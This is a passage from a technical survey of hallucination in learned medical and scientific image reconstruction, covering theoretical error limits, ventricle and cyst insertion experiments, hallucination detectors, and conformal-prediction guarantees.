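In one case, the network trained with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. The researchers then treated that 9 as the true image and simulated 50 noisy recordings of it, and the restorations still showed a 9. The network's accuracy on the 9 was therefore part of the reason it failed on the 4. A theorem in the same paper makes this connection exact for details at least twice as large as η. A consistent method with realistic outputs hallucinates such a detail on x if and only if it recovers x + x_det too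 accurately under the corresponding noise.

The experiment supports the theory, but it is small, and the researchers judged the digits by eye. The kernel size of zero also depends on the collection being finite. People could write endless variations of each digit, and some might share the same small version. The noise-free network could also use differences too slight to see, which a real instrument would not record reliably.

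### Swapping ventricles in brain scans

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain slices and a simulated single-coil scan with eightfold acceleration. They searched the collection for two real images that could have produced the same measurements. Even the closest pairs had measurements that differed by more than plausible noise, so the researchers had to construct pairs themselves.

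The researchers took a slice and replaced its central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, with the ventricle from another slice. They kept only the null-space part of the change, so the altered slice had almost the same measurements as the original. Ventricles usually lie in the same place, so the researchers could automate the process and make 2,000 pairs of original and altered slices. They kept 1,686 after excluding pairs whose measurements were too different, pairs with outputs that did not fit the data, and pairs for which the network's two outputs differed too much relative to the size of the change.

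For each pair, the researchers gave a U-Net the measurements of the original slice. They compared its output with both slices and took the larger error within the ventricle region. This error cannot be smaller than half the distance between the two slices. The network's errors rarely reached this minimum but were of the same order of magnitude. The network typically returned a ventricle that matched neither slice.

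By the triangle inequality, the larger error is always at least half the distance. The useful finding is that this limit is close enough to real errors to be informative. The experiment does not measure how often hallucination occurs, because the researchers constructed the ambiguity and excluded some of the pairs that the network handled differently. They also assumed that the altered slices were realistic.

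Other altered scans suggest which details are at risk. The researchers inserted a cyst of the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain. Its null-space part still looked like a cyst, but the U-Net's output did not show the cyst. They also inserted a larger mass, and removing its measurable part changed its appearance greatly. A consistent method therefore could not have left that mass out completely, although it might still have missed the null-space part.

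### What the limits leave out

A worst case can be extremely rare. In the earlier example of the invisible lesion, the pixel is either 0 or 1, so the kernel size is 1. Any single answer must be wrong by at least 0.5, either for patients who have the lesion or for those who don't. This lower bound is the same whether the lesion affects one patient in ten or one in a million, although the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital.

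*Average Kernel Sizes* addresses this objection with a limit on the average error. It replaces the greatest distance between objects that share a recording with an average distance. Half of this average kernel size is a lower limit on any method's average error, and the whole of it is an upper limit on the average error of the best method. For the invisible lesion, the relevant average is the root-mean-square difference between two randomly chosen patients:

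| Patients with the lesion | Lower limit | Smallest possible root-mean-square error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| One in a million | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |

Unlike the worst-case limit, the average limit falls as the lesion becomes rarer. Because it averages over all patients, a low value does not rule out a large error for the one in a million who has the lesion. The average limit also measures only the size of the error, so it does not distinguish an invented lesion from blur. According to the paper, such limits could help explain why very different methods often reach almost the same error on standard tests, although the similarity could have other causes.

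These limits also depend on which objects count as realistic. Suppose an expert says that the last two values of the four-value signal are always equal. The feasible set for (5, 5) then runs from (10, 0, 5, 5) to (0, 10, 5, 5). Its diameter falls from 20 to 14.1, and the smallest possible worst error falls from 10 to 7.1. The instrument has not improved, and if the real signal is (6, 4, 1, 9), the expert is wrong and the new limit does not apply. In medicine, a set M₁ based on common anatomy could exclude the unusual patient whom the scan is meant to identify.

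When such an assumption is correct, it can remove the ambiguity entirely. Suppose an instrument records two numbers, the sum of a signal's four values and a weighted sum that multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4. If only one value can be nonzero, the readings 6 and 12 can come only from (0, 6, 0, 0). Methods that assume sparsity, meaning that a few numbers are enough to describe an image, use the same principle. Gottschling and colleagues explain that these methods typically avoid detail transfer, provided the assumption holds and the instrument suits it. But the signal (3, 0, 3, 0) also gives the readings 6 and 12, and a method that assumes a single nonzero value would wrongly return (0, 6, 0, 0).

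Researchers usually have only a finite sample of M₁, which can miss the objects that are furthest apart. If a collection contains only (6, 4, 1, 9) and (9, 1, 5, 5), the estimated diameter for the recording (5, 5) is 7.1, but the true diameter is 20. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the estimate rises towards the true value as the sample grows, as long as every kind of realistic object has some chance of appearing in the sample. They don't guarantee that a particular collection is large enough. Their MRI collection contained no natural pairs, so the estimate would have been zero.

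An underestimate still gives a valid but weaker lower limit on the worst error. However, the guarantee that no hallucination exceeds the kernel size can fail, because a larger hallucination may involve an object missing from the sample. In the ventricle experiment, some errors were larger than the distance between the two slices. An estimated diameter is therefore not a safe upper limit on hallucination size.

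The theory also assumes that noise never exceeds ε, but bell-shaped noise has no maximum, so someone has to choose a cut-off. It measures differences as distances, which may not match what matters to a doctor. A slight change in texture over a whole image can count as a larger difference than a small tumour. Iagaru and colleagues partly address this by measuring only a chosen region, but accept that no single measure captures every hallucination.

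### Several answers, a blurred answer or more data

The theorem on inevitable hallucination covers consistent methods whose outputs are close together. It would not cover a method that returned both (10, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 10) for the recording (5, 5). The two answers would show that the recording does not determine the differences within the pairs.

Returning several answers has limits too. Iagaru and colleagues judge a set of answers by its worst member, so adding more answers does not reduce the error they calculate. A diffusion model can still hallucinate if it returns ten similar images when the feasible set contains very different ones. A doctor who sees many images but bases the diagnosis on one faces the same risk as with a single-image method.

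A method can also return a blurred image. If real signals always contain steep differences, the flat answer (5, 5, 5, 5) is not realistic, so it does not count as a hallucination under this definition. It also has the smallest possible worst-case error, but it loses detail, as in the trade-off between realism and error.

Some learned systems may already do this. Iagaru and colleagues studied a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5 metres. They divided the images into more than 160,000 small patches, simple enough that many shared a recording. The model's worst errors were close to half the diameter of the estimated feasible sets. The researchers take this to mean that the model was predicting values near the middle of each set, which made its images less sharp.

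More or better measurements reduce the ambiguity itself. The following table shows the effect of additional readings for the signal (6, 4, 1, 9). It assumes that the faint reading is accurate to within 0.05 and all the others are exact.

| What the instrument records | Diameter of the feasible set | Smallest possible worst error for this recording |
|---|---|---|
| Two pair averages | 20 | 10 |
| The averages and the faint difference within the first pair | 15.8 | 7.9 |
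| The averages and the average of the two middle values | 10 | 5 |
| The averages, the middle average and the first value | 0 | 0 |

The faint difference and the middle average each add one number, but the middle average reduces the diameter much more. Choosing useful measurements can therefore matter as much as collecting more of them. The limits in *Average Kernel Sizes* depend on the instrument, the noise and a collection of example objects, so engineers can calculate them before training a network. In principle, they could compare scan designs to find which leaves the least for the prior to fill in. In MRI, a design that leaves less to the prior may need a longer scan, which would lose some of the time that learned reconstruction saves.

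## Can false detail be detected without a true image to compare?

After scanning a patient, a hospital has the measurements, the reconstruction and usually a reasonable forward model, but no true image. It can use these to check data consistency, which can catch intrinsic hallucinations but not extrinsic ones. Any method for detecting extrinsic hallucinations has to use outside knowledge about what objects usually look like, and that knowledge may be wrong for an unusual patient.

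### Training a detector on planted errors

A network could gain this knowledge from images with the false parts marked, but experts rarely agree on where those parts are. Kim and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves. Their HalluGen dataset, from December 2025, contains 4,350 images, three for each of 1,450 brain slices. To imitate measurements from a scanner with a weak magnet, the researchers changed the contrast of good scans, reduced the resolution fourfold and blurred the result.

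One image in each set of three is an ordinary reconstruction by diffusion posterior sampling. The other two each contain one to three false patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide. The software planted intrinsic hallucinations by reversing the measurement step inside the patches, which moved their content away from the recording. It planted extrinsic ones by leaving the measurement step unchanged and pushing the patches away from the true image, both in pixel values and in features computed by a pretrained vision network. Throughout, the diffusion model kept pulling the image towards realistic anatomy. The software stopped pushing shortly before the end so that the model could refine the patches, and it discarded any result that did not fit the intended type.

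Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Inside the patches, however, the overlap between the image's tissue regions and those in the true image fell from 0.86 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers then trained a small network that receives a reconstruction and its measurements and scores how likely the image is to contain a hallucination. They report its AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, which equals the chance that a random image with a hallucination scores higher than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The last column of the table shows what each AUC could mean in practice, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

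| Test images | AUC | Clean images flagged if the detector catches 80% of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Planted intrinsic hallucinations | 0.91 | 15% |
| Planted extrinsic hallucinations | 0.77 | 42% |
| Outputs of real restoration networks | 0.73 | 49% |

For the last row, people labelled 300 outputs from three existing networks. A detector with an AUC of 0.73 would be hard to use in a clinic. If 5% of images contained a hallucination, the detector would flag about 505 of every 1,000 images, and only 40 of those would contain one.

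A detector can score above 0.5 on extrinsic hallucinations even though they fit the data, as the invisible lesion shows. An ideal sampler draws the lesion in 10% of images, and nine out of ten of those lesions are false. A detector that flagged every drawn lesion would have an AUC of 0.74 on these images, without any information about which patients are ill. It would also flag every real lesion that the sampler happened to draw, and miss every lesion that the sampler left out.

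The HalluGen detector may use subtler clues, but it also has to rely on what was common in its training data. All of that data came from healthy adults, so the detector was not trained to distinguish real tumours from errors.

### When repeated samples disagree

A diffusion model can produce many images from one recording, and differences among them are a natural warning sign. If a sampler gives equal weight to all 121 whole-number signals that fit the recorded pair averages (5, 5), it might return (2, 8, 7, 3) and then (9, 1, 4, 6). Over many draws, each value ranges from 0 to 10, while the pair averages stay at 5. A map of this variation would correctly show that the recording does not determine the individual values.

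Now suppose that every training signal began with 9 and 1 and ended with two equal values. The sampler returns (9, 1, 5, 5) every time, so the samples do not vary even if the truth is (6, 4, 1, 9). Drawing more samples does not help, because they all come from the same mistaken prior.

Even a well-calibrated sampler can give a warning that is hard to act on. With the invisible lesion, ten ideal draws have a 65% chance of showing the lesion at least once, whether or not the patient has it. The warning is useful because the doctor learns from it that the scan cannot settle the question. If the sampler draws the lesion in only 2% of images, the chance of seeing it in ten draws falls to 18%. If the training data contained no such lesions, all ten images may show healthy tissue even when the patient has one.

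Iagaru and colleagues similarly object that variation among samples is a reliable measure of hallucination only if the sampler produces realistic images with roughly the right probabilities, which researchers have no general way to guarantee. In a satellite example, they altered a detail of the scene in a way that hardly changed the coarse image, treated the altered scene as the truth, and drew 11 sharpened images from a diffusion model. The seven they kept for analysis were all close to the original scene and therefore wrong about the detail. Someone who took a majority vote among the samples would have accepted the false version.

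Deep learning methods can also give unreliable uncertainty estimates even when they estimate images very accurately, according to evaluations cited in *A Plug-and-Play Method with Inpainting Network for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging* (Wang, Tang and Repetti, 2023).

### Searching a dataset for a different answer

Another way to expose ambiguity is to look for a real object that fits the same recording but is very different from the one in the reconstruction. Iagaru and colleagues propose a search that does not depend on the reconstruction method. Software first predicts the recording that each object in a large dataset of realistic objects would produce. When a new recording arrives, the software keeps the objects whose predicted recordings match it to within the noise, then finds the two that differ most by a chosen measure.

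When two possible true images produce the same measurements, any method's worst error is at least half the distance between them. A person then looks at the two images and judges whether one realistic reconstruction could be right about both.

If the dataset has no matching objects, the search is inconclusive. This happened with the fastMRI brain slices, where even the closest pairs of recordings differed by more than noise. The researchers had no agreed noise level for the scans, so they tested the difference by giving both recordings of a pair to a U-Net. The outputs kept details found in only one of the two slices, so the difference between the recordings was usable information.

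The shortened scans may still have been ambiguous despite this failure. Each contains thousands of values, so two patients are very unlikely to match on all of them by chance. A far larger dataset might help, but whole images may have too many possible variations.

Satellite images were easier because each pixel of the coarse image depends only on a small area of the sharp one. The researchers had only 179 pairs of images, but they cut them into patches 16 pixels wide in the sharp version and 4 in the coarse version, and many patches had a match. For a new image, the software can show two very different possibilities for each patch and leave areas dark where it found no real alternative.

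Looking at each patch separately can overstate the ambiguity, because the surroundings might rule out some of the alternatives. In one example, the search returned farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but fits the coarse image. A limited dataset can understate the ambiguity, because it may lack the most different patch that would fit. The result is best treated as a list of places to examine.

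### Pasting in a detail that the instrument cannot see

The second procedure from Iagaru and colleagues examines one particular reconstruction. A radiologist might want to know whether a cyst in the image is invented, or whether the network has missed a tumour in an area that looks healthy. The procedure works only if the forward model is known and linear, and it has five steps:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the recording.
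2. Choose an alternative for the region in question, such as a cyst from another patient's scan. To test whether an existing feature is real, choose a plain area instead.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the alternative within that region. The difference is the change needed to turn one into the other.
4. Remove the part of this change that the instrument would record, and add the null-space part to the reconstruction, blending the edges.
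5. Look at the result.

If the result looks real and clearly shows the alternative, both versions fit the data and the reconstruction cannot show which is correct. If it looks real but still shows the original feature, the data support that feature. If it looks wrong, the alternative depends on content that the instrument would have recorded, so a method that fits the data cannot have substituted one version for the other.

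Suppose the reconstruction is (9, 1, 5, 5) and a reader wants to test whether the steep drop in the first pair is real. Replacing that pair with a flat one, (5, 5), requires a change of (-4, 4, 0, 0). This change keeps the pair's average the same, so it lies entirely in the null space. The result, (5, 5, 5, 5), has no drop but would produce the same recording. Now suppose the reader wants to test whether the first pair could be (9, 9). The change is (0, 8, 0, 0), and its null-space part is again (-4, 4, 0, 0). Adding only that part gives (5, 5, 5, 5), in which the first pair is not bright. The recording therefore rules out (9, 9), although it cannot confirm the drop.

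This is how the researchers inserted the pineal cyst that the U-Net failed to show. They could also add or remove blood vessels while barely changing the network's output.

Repeating the scan would not have revealed the error. When the researchers treated the altered scan as the truth and added different noise to its recording each time, all 11 U-Net outputs left out the abnormality. In that region, the outputs differed from one another by only about 1% of the size of the missing detail.

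The larger mass could not be added without detection, because much of it would have shown up in the recording. The researchers were unsure whether its null-space part, which the recording would not capture, could pass for real tissue on its own.

Researchers edited a satellite image to replace buildings in good condition with ones in poor condition. Almost all of the change was in the null space and the result looked realistic, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from the coarse image. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the null-space part of the change only blurred them. Any method that fits the data must therefore show something similar there, so a user can trust that the houses existed.

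Unlike looking for suspicious features, this procedure lets a radiologist investigate a lesion that the image does not show. But someone has to think of the right alternative first. Failing to paste in one kind of tumour is little evidence against a smaller one or one with a different contrast. The procedure also shows only what is possible, so a very rare cyst and a very common one get the same result if both fit the recording. Whoever judges whether the result looks real is relying on their own informal prior.

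### Can the structure be removed?

A statistical test can replace this visual judgment with a rule. Repetti, Pereyra and Wiaux (2018), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems via Convex Optimization*, start from the most likely image and test whether a structure in it could be absent from the true object. Their test compares two sets of images.

One set contains images without the structure. To define it, the researchers fill the area by smoothing in values from its surroundings, and allow small departures from that filling. The other set contains images that fit the recording and are not too unlikely under the prior. If g(x) is the penalty that the prior gives to an image x, x̂ is the likeliest image and N is the number of pixels, an image belongs to this second set only if

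g(x) ≤ g(x̂) + N(1 + √(16 log(3/α) / N)).

If the prior is correct, the true image is in this set with probability at least 1 - α. The researchers used α = 0.01, for 99% confidence. For their simulated radio images of 65,536 pixels, the formula allows images with a penalty up to about twice that of the most likely image.

The software starts with an image that lacks the structure, moves to the nearest image in the likely set, then moves to the nearest image without the structure, and repeats these two steps. If the likely set overlaps the set of images without the structure, the process ends at an image that fits the data, is likely enough, and lacks the structure. The user can inspect this image as a counterexample. If the sets do not overlap, every image in the likely set contains the structure, so the test confirms it.

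The share of the structure that the test confirms is the remaining distance between the sets divided by the strength of the structure in the original reconstruction. The table shows these shares for simulated observations of W28, the remains of a supernova, at the lowest noise level tested.

| Measurements per pixel | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Faint background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 95.5% | 2.5% | 16.4% |
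| 0.75 | 1.3% | 96.2% | 11.1% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 96.6% | 18.8% | 40.1% |

The software stops before the distance reaches exactly zero, so the researchers treated shares below 3% as no confirmation. The test always confirmed source 2 and never confirmed source 1. It confirmed source 3 only when there were enough measurements, and never at the highest noise level. In a simulated brain scan with four receiver coils, it confirmed about 97% of one structure.

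An unconfirmed structure may still be real. Repetti and colleagues point out that the sets can overlap even when the probability that the structure is absent is tiny. The likely set is deliberately larger than necessary, so the test is less likely to confirm a false structure but more likely to miss a real one.

The guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose a prior treats steep drops as normal and flat signals as nearly impossible. For the recording (5, 5), the flat signal could then fall outside the likely set, and the test would confirm a drop in the first pair even though the instrument recorded nothing about it. The pasting procedure would show that the drop can be removed without changing the data. Confirmation therefore reflects the data and the prior together, and the test doesn't measure how much each contributes.

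The prior also has to be log-concave, which implies that an image halfway between two others is never less likely than the less likely of the two. Simple priors that favour smoothness or sparsity can meet this condition. The prior in the invisible lesion example does not, because the lesion's pixel is either 0 or 1 and never 0.5. Diffusion models typically learn several separate clusters of likely images, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

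The test's result also depends on how "absent" is defined. Wang and colleagues note that users of the original test have to set several tolerances by hand, including how smooth the filled area must be. They replaced the hand-made filling with a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, and the results looked more realistic. The outcome then depends on how the network represents normal tissue. If a vessel could explain the data as well as a lesion, but the network only ever fills the gap with plain tissue, the test might confirm the lesion because it never compared the lesion with a vessel.

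### Testing a system against complete scans

Unlike a hospital with a single shortened scan, developers can take complete scans, discard some of the data, and compare a system's output with the original. The main difficulty is finding small errors in otherwise good images, because ordinary scores average over the whole image.

Kim and colleagues tested LPIPS, a popular measure of how similar two pictures look, on the HalluGen images. Its AUC was 0.51 on intrinsic hallucinations and 0.50 on extrinsic ones, so it did about as well as guessing. The researchers propose a score called SHAFE, which uses a pretrained vision network to compare each patch of an output with the same patch of the true image and gives the largest differences far more weight. If one patch in 100 differs by 0.2 and the others by 0.1, the plain average is 0.101, while SHAFE with its usual setting gives almost 0.2.

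On the 300 outputs of real networks, the best version of SHAFE, which uses the true image, had an AUC of 0.79. The detector that never saw the true image had an AUC of 0.73, so having the true image helped less than one might expect. This may be partly because people supplied the labels, and they often disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

The sFRC method of Kc and colleagues also works patch by patch. The letters stand for scanning Fourier ring correlation, a two-dimensional relative of the measure that cryo-EM researchers use to compare half-maps. The software splits the restored patch and the reference patch into waves and groups the waves by fineness. For each group q, it computes

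FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² Σ|F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the strengths and positions of the waves in the two patches, written as complex numbers, and * marks the complex conjugate. A value of 1 means that the patches agree perfectly at that level of detail. Agreement is usually good for coarse shapes and falls as the detail gets finer. If it drops below a set value too early, the software flags the patch as a possible hallucination.

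The user has to decide what counts as too early. For CT images restored from a quarter of the original resolution, the researchers marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images, then chose a limit that caught them, which requires agreement down to detail that repeats about every 3 millimetres. Correct content tended to hide the errors in patches 96 pixels wide or larger, and patches of 32 pixels or smaller caused too many false alarms, so they chose 64-pixel patches.

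The method also found errors unlike those it was tuned on. In one restored image, some fat had the brightness of air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this error could seriously mislead them. The method missed some false patches, but it often caught the same problem on a nearby slice.

For MRI, the researchers set the limit by matching the flagged patches to the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues on one image. They then tested that limit on 196 patches from four other images. The table also includes the Hellinger distance, the basis of the Hallucination Index that Tivnan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Lower values are meant to be better in both columns.

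| Reconstruction | Share of data used | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged by sFRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | all | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| Conventional | half | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| Conventional | a third | 0.233 | 30.6% |
| U-Net | a third | 0.230 | 21.9% |
| Total variation | a third | 0.223 | 21.4% |

The sFRC results change with the amount of data lost, as they should. A medical officer reviewed the flagged patches with the researchers and found that nearly every patch had a fault, such as a missing fold or thickened grey matter. Some of these faults might not affect a diagnosis. Both sFRC and the hallucination maps also missed some distorted folds.

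However, sFRC flags patches where an image fails to match its reference, whether the cause is invented detail or blur, so a flagged patch need not contain a hallucination. The conventional method uses no learned prior, and many of its errors are visible artefacts caused by the missing data. In the CT results, bicubic interpolation, which enlarges an image smoothly without inventing texture, had 36.8% of its patches flagged on the smooth images, against 3.7% for the generative adversarial network. The network restored more of the image correctly, but most people would say that it hallucinated and the interpolation did not.

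### One number for a whole image

The Hallucination Index takes a different approach. As Kc and colleagues describe it, the index compares the distribution of reconstructed images with that of reference images and returns a single number. The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

H = √(1 - Σ√(pq)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If a lesion appears in 10% of reference images and 30% of reconstructions, the distance is 0.18. If it appears in 10% of both, the distance is 0, even if the reconstructions show it in the wrong patients.

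In the MRI test, the complete scan scored worst on the index, and scores improved as the researchers removed data. Kc and colleagues take this as evidence that a global score can miss local hallucinations, but the evidence is limited because the scores come from four images and mostly differ by less than their spread. The complete scan also contained noise that the reference did not, which may have worsened its score. On the smooth CT images, plain interpolation scored 0.216 on the index and the generative adversarial network scored 0.328. If blur is not hallucination, the index ranked these two correctly and sFRC did not. The developers of sFRC made this comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

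### Using these measures before deployment

A developer could use sFRC to find the level of detail at which a system starts to fail. Kc and colleagues did this with a method that reconstructs CT images from only 36 viewing angles. sFRC flagged nothing when they required agreement down to about 3 millimetres, but it flagged several areas when they required agreement down to 2 millimetres and used smaller patches. The medical officer confirmed errors in those areas, including an altered bowel wall and missing muscle boundaries. Whether the system is good enough depends on whether doctors need to see detail that fine.

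The limits seem to carry over between methods that do the same job. For MRI with a third of the data, the best limit was 0.16 for the U-Net and 0.17 for total variation. A developer could therefore set the limit with an older system and use that limit to test a new one. The researchers expect this to work only if the amount of missing data and the clinical use stay the same.

These tests can also guide a hospital's later checks, when there is no true image. If a system often loses small folds or adds plaques, a radiologist knows to try pasting in or removing those details. The complete scans used for testing need to include the kinds of patients and diseases the hospital sees, and HalluGen's scans of healthy brains do not.

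## Can the error be bounded with a statistical guarantee?

Developers who have complete scans can use them to calculate a margin of error for future patients, usually with a method called conformal prediction. It works with any reconstruction system, however poor, and doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

### The 90th smallest of 99 errors

Suppose a hospital has complete scans of 99 patients, the calibration cases, that were not used to train the system. Software discards part of each scan, the system reconstructs an image from the rest, and the hospital records the absolute difference between a brain structure's volume in that image and in the complete scan. For a 90% target, the hospital takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 7 millilitres, the hospital reports the volume it measures in each new patient with a margin of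 plus or minus 7 millilitres.

The guarantee requires the new patient and the 99 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's unknown error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest. It falls within the margin if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90 in 100.

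For n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate α, the margin q is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee as

1 - α ≤ P(new error ≤ q) ≤ 1 - α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. If the required rank is greater than n, the margin is infinite, so a finite margin requires at least 99 cases for a 99% target and 999 for a 99.9% target. The guarantee holds even for a poor system, but the margin will be wide.

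The probability in this formula is an average over random choices of both the calibration patients and the new patient. A hospital that uses one calibration set for years may have one whose true success rate is below 90%. With 99 cases, the true success rate varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

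### An average over patients

The guarantee can hold even when the margin is too small for every patient of one kind. Suppose 5% of patients have the invisible lesion from the earlier example, and the system always returns 0 for the pixel that should be 1. If five of the 99 calibration patients have the lesion, 94 errors are 0 and five are 1. The 90th smallest error is 0, so the hospital attaches a margin of zero to every image. That margin is right for 95% of new patients, more than the promised 90%, but wrong for everyone with the lesion. With a 99% target, the margin is the largest error, 1. The interval then runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, so it always contains the true value but does nothing to narrow it down.

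A guarantee for each patient would be better, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible recording, whatever the mix of patients. For any recording and any value, such as a tumour of 500 millilitres, there could be an extremely rare kind of patient with exactly that recording and that tumour. The calibration set would almost certainly not include one, so it can't show whether such patients exist. For the guarantee to hold, the interval for that recording must therefore include 500 at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other value, so the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The proof assumes that each exact recording has zero probability, which is realistic for a scan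 with thousands of noisy values.

A hospital can get separate guarantees for children and adults by calculating a margin for each group, provided it has enough calibration cases in each. If the answer is a category, the hospital can also group patients by their true category. To decide whether "lesion" belongs in the answer, the software then uses only calibration patients who have the lesion. In the example, the system is wrong about all of them, so the answer for every new patient is "lesion or no lesion", an ambiguity that the margin of zero did not show.

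### Margins for pixels, diagnoses and sharpened photographs

Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, gave every pixel its own interval. Their network returns an image along with a lower and an upper margin for each pixel. The most successful of four versions learned to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's value. Calibration then multiplies all the margins by one number, the smallest for which

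average share of pixels missed + √(log(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

With probability at least 1 - δ over the choice of calibration images, the intervals will then miss, on average, at most a fraction α of the pixels in new images. The researchers set both α and δ to 10%. For their 3,474 knee MRI calibration slices, the second term is 0.018, so the intervals may miss up to 8.2% of the calibration pixels. For their 100 images of white blood cells, the term is 0.107, which is larger than α itself, but the experiments used a tighter formula.

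In a third test, the network sharpened images of a fly's brain fourfold. The intervals shrank to zero at every fourth pixel, because the coarse input contained exactly those pixels. On a knee scan, the intervals were wide around a false feature, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. It allows a tenth of the pixels to lie outside their intervals. In a 320 × 320 image that is 10,240 pixels, which could include all 300 pixels of a false vessel. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the missed pixels may be the hardest ones, so they compared the miss rates of narrow and wide intervals.

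Other versions give a margin for a single number. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, bound the image-quality score a reconstruction would get if it could be compared with the true image. A doctor may care more about a diagnosis. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a classifier that looks for tears in the meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage. From a shortened scan, the method gives an interval for the score the classifier would give the true image. If the interval is too wide, the scanner keeps collecting data. The interval does not account for the classifier's own mistakes, so it can be narrow and contain that score even when the classifier misses a tear.

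For generative super-resolution, which sharpens coarse photographs, Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, mark the area of an image that a viewer can trust. The system produces several outputs for one input and trusts the pixels that vary by no more than a threshold. Calibration picks the highest threshold for which

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

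where eᵢ is the worst error inside the trusted area of calibration image i, on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra 3 allows for the worst possible error in the new image. Averaged over images, the worst error in the trusted area is then at most α.

A false detail that appears in every output would pass any threshold. The guarantee would still hold, but if such errors are common, it may hold only when no part of the image is trusted. In one test, people marked the visible differences between outputs and true photographs, and the method marked large parts of the example images as untrusted. Those parts did contain errors in colour, texture or lighting. The trusted area grew when the researchers compared blurred versions of the images, but blurring also hides small errors, including some of the false fine detail that super-resolution can add.

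The calibration photographs must also be new to the model, which is hard to ensure if it trained on much of the internet. Adame and colleagues prove that the bound on the average error roughly doubles if half the calibration photographs were in the training data.

### CHEM: looking for false texture

Li and colleagues use conformal margins to find which details of an image are at risk of being hallucinated. Their Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric (CHEM), from December 2025, first breaks the image into many small patterns and records the strength of each. The patterns can be wavelets, which each have a position and a scale, or shearlets, which are elongated and also have a direction.

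The simplest wavelets split each pair of values into its average and half its difference, apart from scaling. For the true signal (6, 4, 1, 9), the half-differences are 1 and -4. For the reconstruction (9, 1, 5, 5) they are 4 and 0, so the errors are 3 and 4, while both averages are correct. If calibration gives each half-difference a margin of 2, the errors exceed it by 1 and 2. CHEM records these excesses. For pattern j, it is the average over test images of

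min{max(|error in pattern j| - margin for pattern j, 0), θ},

where the cap θ stops one bad pattern from dominating the total. The score for a model is the mean over all patterns. Li and colleagues set the margins to cover 99% of cases and θ to 1. Because the formula uses the true image, they compute CHEM on a test set and not on new recordings.

Their main theorem shows why wavelets help. If a false structure of total size ‖h‖ is made up of only s wavelet patterns, at least one of them has a strength of ‖h‖/√s or more. A structure of size 10 in four patterns must reach at least 5 in one of them, well above a margin of 2. Spread over 100 patterns, it need not exceed 1 in any of them. When ‖h‖/√s is larger than the margin, the chance of missing the structure falls exponentially with the square of the difference. A second theorem shows that CHEM captures at least 90% of the error in a group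 of patterns if the margins there are at most 10% of the error, but this assumes that the margins are already small where the model hallucinates.

The margins come from the model's own errors, so a low score doesn't mean the errors are small. If a model gets one pattern wrong by 4 in every image, the margin for that pattern is 4 and its CHEM value is 0. For any model, about 1% of cases exceed each margin, provided the test images resemble the calibration images. CHEM therefore measures how far a model's rarest errors exceed its usual ones, not how often it hallucinates.

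Li and colleagues also studied why U-shaped networks, such as the U-Net, make errors, and proved that no such network of fixed size can be accurate on every input. For an image 64 pixels wide, increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the minimum error by only about 0.1%. The proof assumes that the correct output changes only moderately when the input changes. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for problems with severe ambiguity, unless an extra rule selects a stable answer.

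In the main experiment, three kinds of network removed blur from galaxy images. The researchers trained each on the same 10,000 images and tested it on 2,232 others. When trained on squared error, the U-Net (7.8 million parameters) produced distinct false textures, which CHEM highlighted. Learnlets, a wavelet-like network with 21,673 parameters, had a similar squared error but a much lower CHEM score, and its images showed no obvious false texture. SUNet, with 99 million parameters, produced no obvious false texture either, so size alone does not explain the difference.

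As training continued, the U-Net's training error kept falling, but its CHEM score on the test images began to rise. Li and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern, because they compared error on training images with hallucination on test images.

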